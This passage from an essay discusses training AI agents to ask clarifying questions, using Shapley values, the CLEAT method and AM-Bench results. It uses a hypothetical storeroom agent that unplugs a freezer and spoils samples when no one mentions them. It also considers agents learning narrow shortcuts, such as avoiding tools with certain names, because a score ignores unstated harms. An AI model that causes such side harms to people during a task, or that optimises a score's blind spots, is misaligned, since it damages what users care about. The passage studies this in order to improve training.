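Developers could try to correct all this through training, most obviously by rewarding agents for finishing tasks and letting them discover which questions help. *Asking What Matters*, the study of software-writing agents, estimates which kinds of missing information affect success using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the things that contributed to it. To calculate them, one adds the pieces of information one at a time, notes how much each raises the chance of success, and averages each piece's effect over every possible order.

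Suppose the storeroom agent might learn which room to clear, the code for the door, or both. Its chance of emptying the right room is 0 if it doesn't know the room, 0.2 if it knows only the room (someone may let it in), and 0.9 if it knows both. These numbers are invented.

1. If it learns the room first, the room adds 0.2 and the code then adds 0.7.
2. If it learns the code first, the code adds nothing and the room then adds 0.9.
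3. The averages are 0.55 for the room and 0.35 for the code, which together make 0.9.

A third piece of information might be that the freezer must stay on. This has no effect on whether the room is empty, so it adds nothing, whatever order the pieces are added in, and its Shapley value is 0. An agent that learned from these values which questions to ask would never ask about the freezer.

The result changes if success also requires the samples to be frozen on Friday. If the agent always unplugs the freezer unless somebody tells it not to, the three values become 0.33 for the room, 0.23 for the code and 0.33 for the freezer. The instruction about the freezer is now worth as much as knowing which room to clear, although only the definition of success has changed.

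Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train an agent on the value of individual questions. They start from a point in a conversation and let the agent continue from there several times. In some continuations it first asks a chosen question, and in the others it proceeds as it normally would:

value of a question = average result when the agent asks it first − average result when the agent proceeds as usual

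An agent that proceeds as usual can still ask its own questions, so the difference measures only what the chosen question adds. A question has zero value if its answer cannot change the decision, as when an agent asks which airline a traveller prefers but both possible flights are with the same airline.

This measure resembles the value of information, but it is calculated for the actual agent rather than an ideal decision maker. If the agent ignores or misuses an answer, the question has little or even negative value. These values change as the agent improves, so the researchers keep measuring them during training. They use the results to jointly train the agent and a small *controller* that predicts the value of each possible question. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is above zero.

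The researchers tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on four sets of tests covering travel planning, customer service and requests with missing or false information. Their agent had the highest average score in all ten settings. It beat the best alternative by 13.2 percentage points on travel planning and by 6.5 points at judging whether a request lacked information. The agent also improved when the researchers removed the controller after training, so it had learned more than how to follow the controller's advice.

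This training would not teach an agent to ask about the samples if the score ignored whether they thawed. Suppose the agent empties the room in nine out of ten continuations, whether or not it first asks about the freezer. The question then has zero value, or slightly negative value if the score includes a penalty for taking up the manager's time, so the controller will not ask it. More training of this kind would make the agent more reliable at not asking. If the score counted thawed samples as a failure, the question would have a high value and the agent would learn to ask it.

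In AM-Bench, the value of asking about a gap depends on how the agent is scored. Agents completed 13.8% of jobs when the goal was missing and 77.0% when everything was stated, so an agent rewarded for completion could gain up to 63 percentage points by asking for the goal. It would gain nothing by asking about a missing constraint, since it already completes 77.5% of those jobs. An agent rewarded for success, which also requires compliance, could gain up to 64 points by asking for the goal and 76.5 by asking about the constraint. Questions about constraints, which agents asked least often, would then be the most valuable to learn.

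Someone still has to write the score, and they can include only harms they have thought of. The method also needs a list of possible questions to compare. Huang, Zhang and colleagues use a fixed procedure that produces a limited set of candidates at each point. The agent can still ask questions of its own, but it cannot learn the value of steering towards a question that this procedure never produces.

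The hope is presumably that an agent trained on many harms somebody thought of would learn to ask about others. This is plausible, since language models have already learned a great deal about what people mind losing, and the training might only have to teach them to use it. But an agent could also learn something much narrower. If a developer trained it on AM-Bench's jobs and rewarded success, it might simply learn to leave alone any tool with "profile" or "packet" in its name, because using one is never right in those jobs. Or it might learn to begin every job by asking whether anything is off limits. That would be a reasonable habit, but the user would still have to remember to mention the freezer.

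To find out, a developer could train an agent on some kinds of harm, such as exposed credentials and deleted files, and then test it on quite different ones, such as spoiled samples and discarded letters. Each test would also need a matching harmless case, such as an empty freezer in place of one holding samples.
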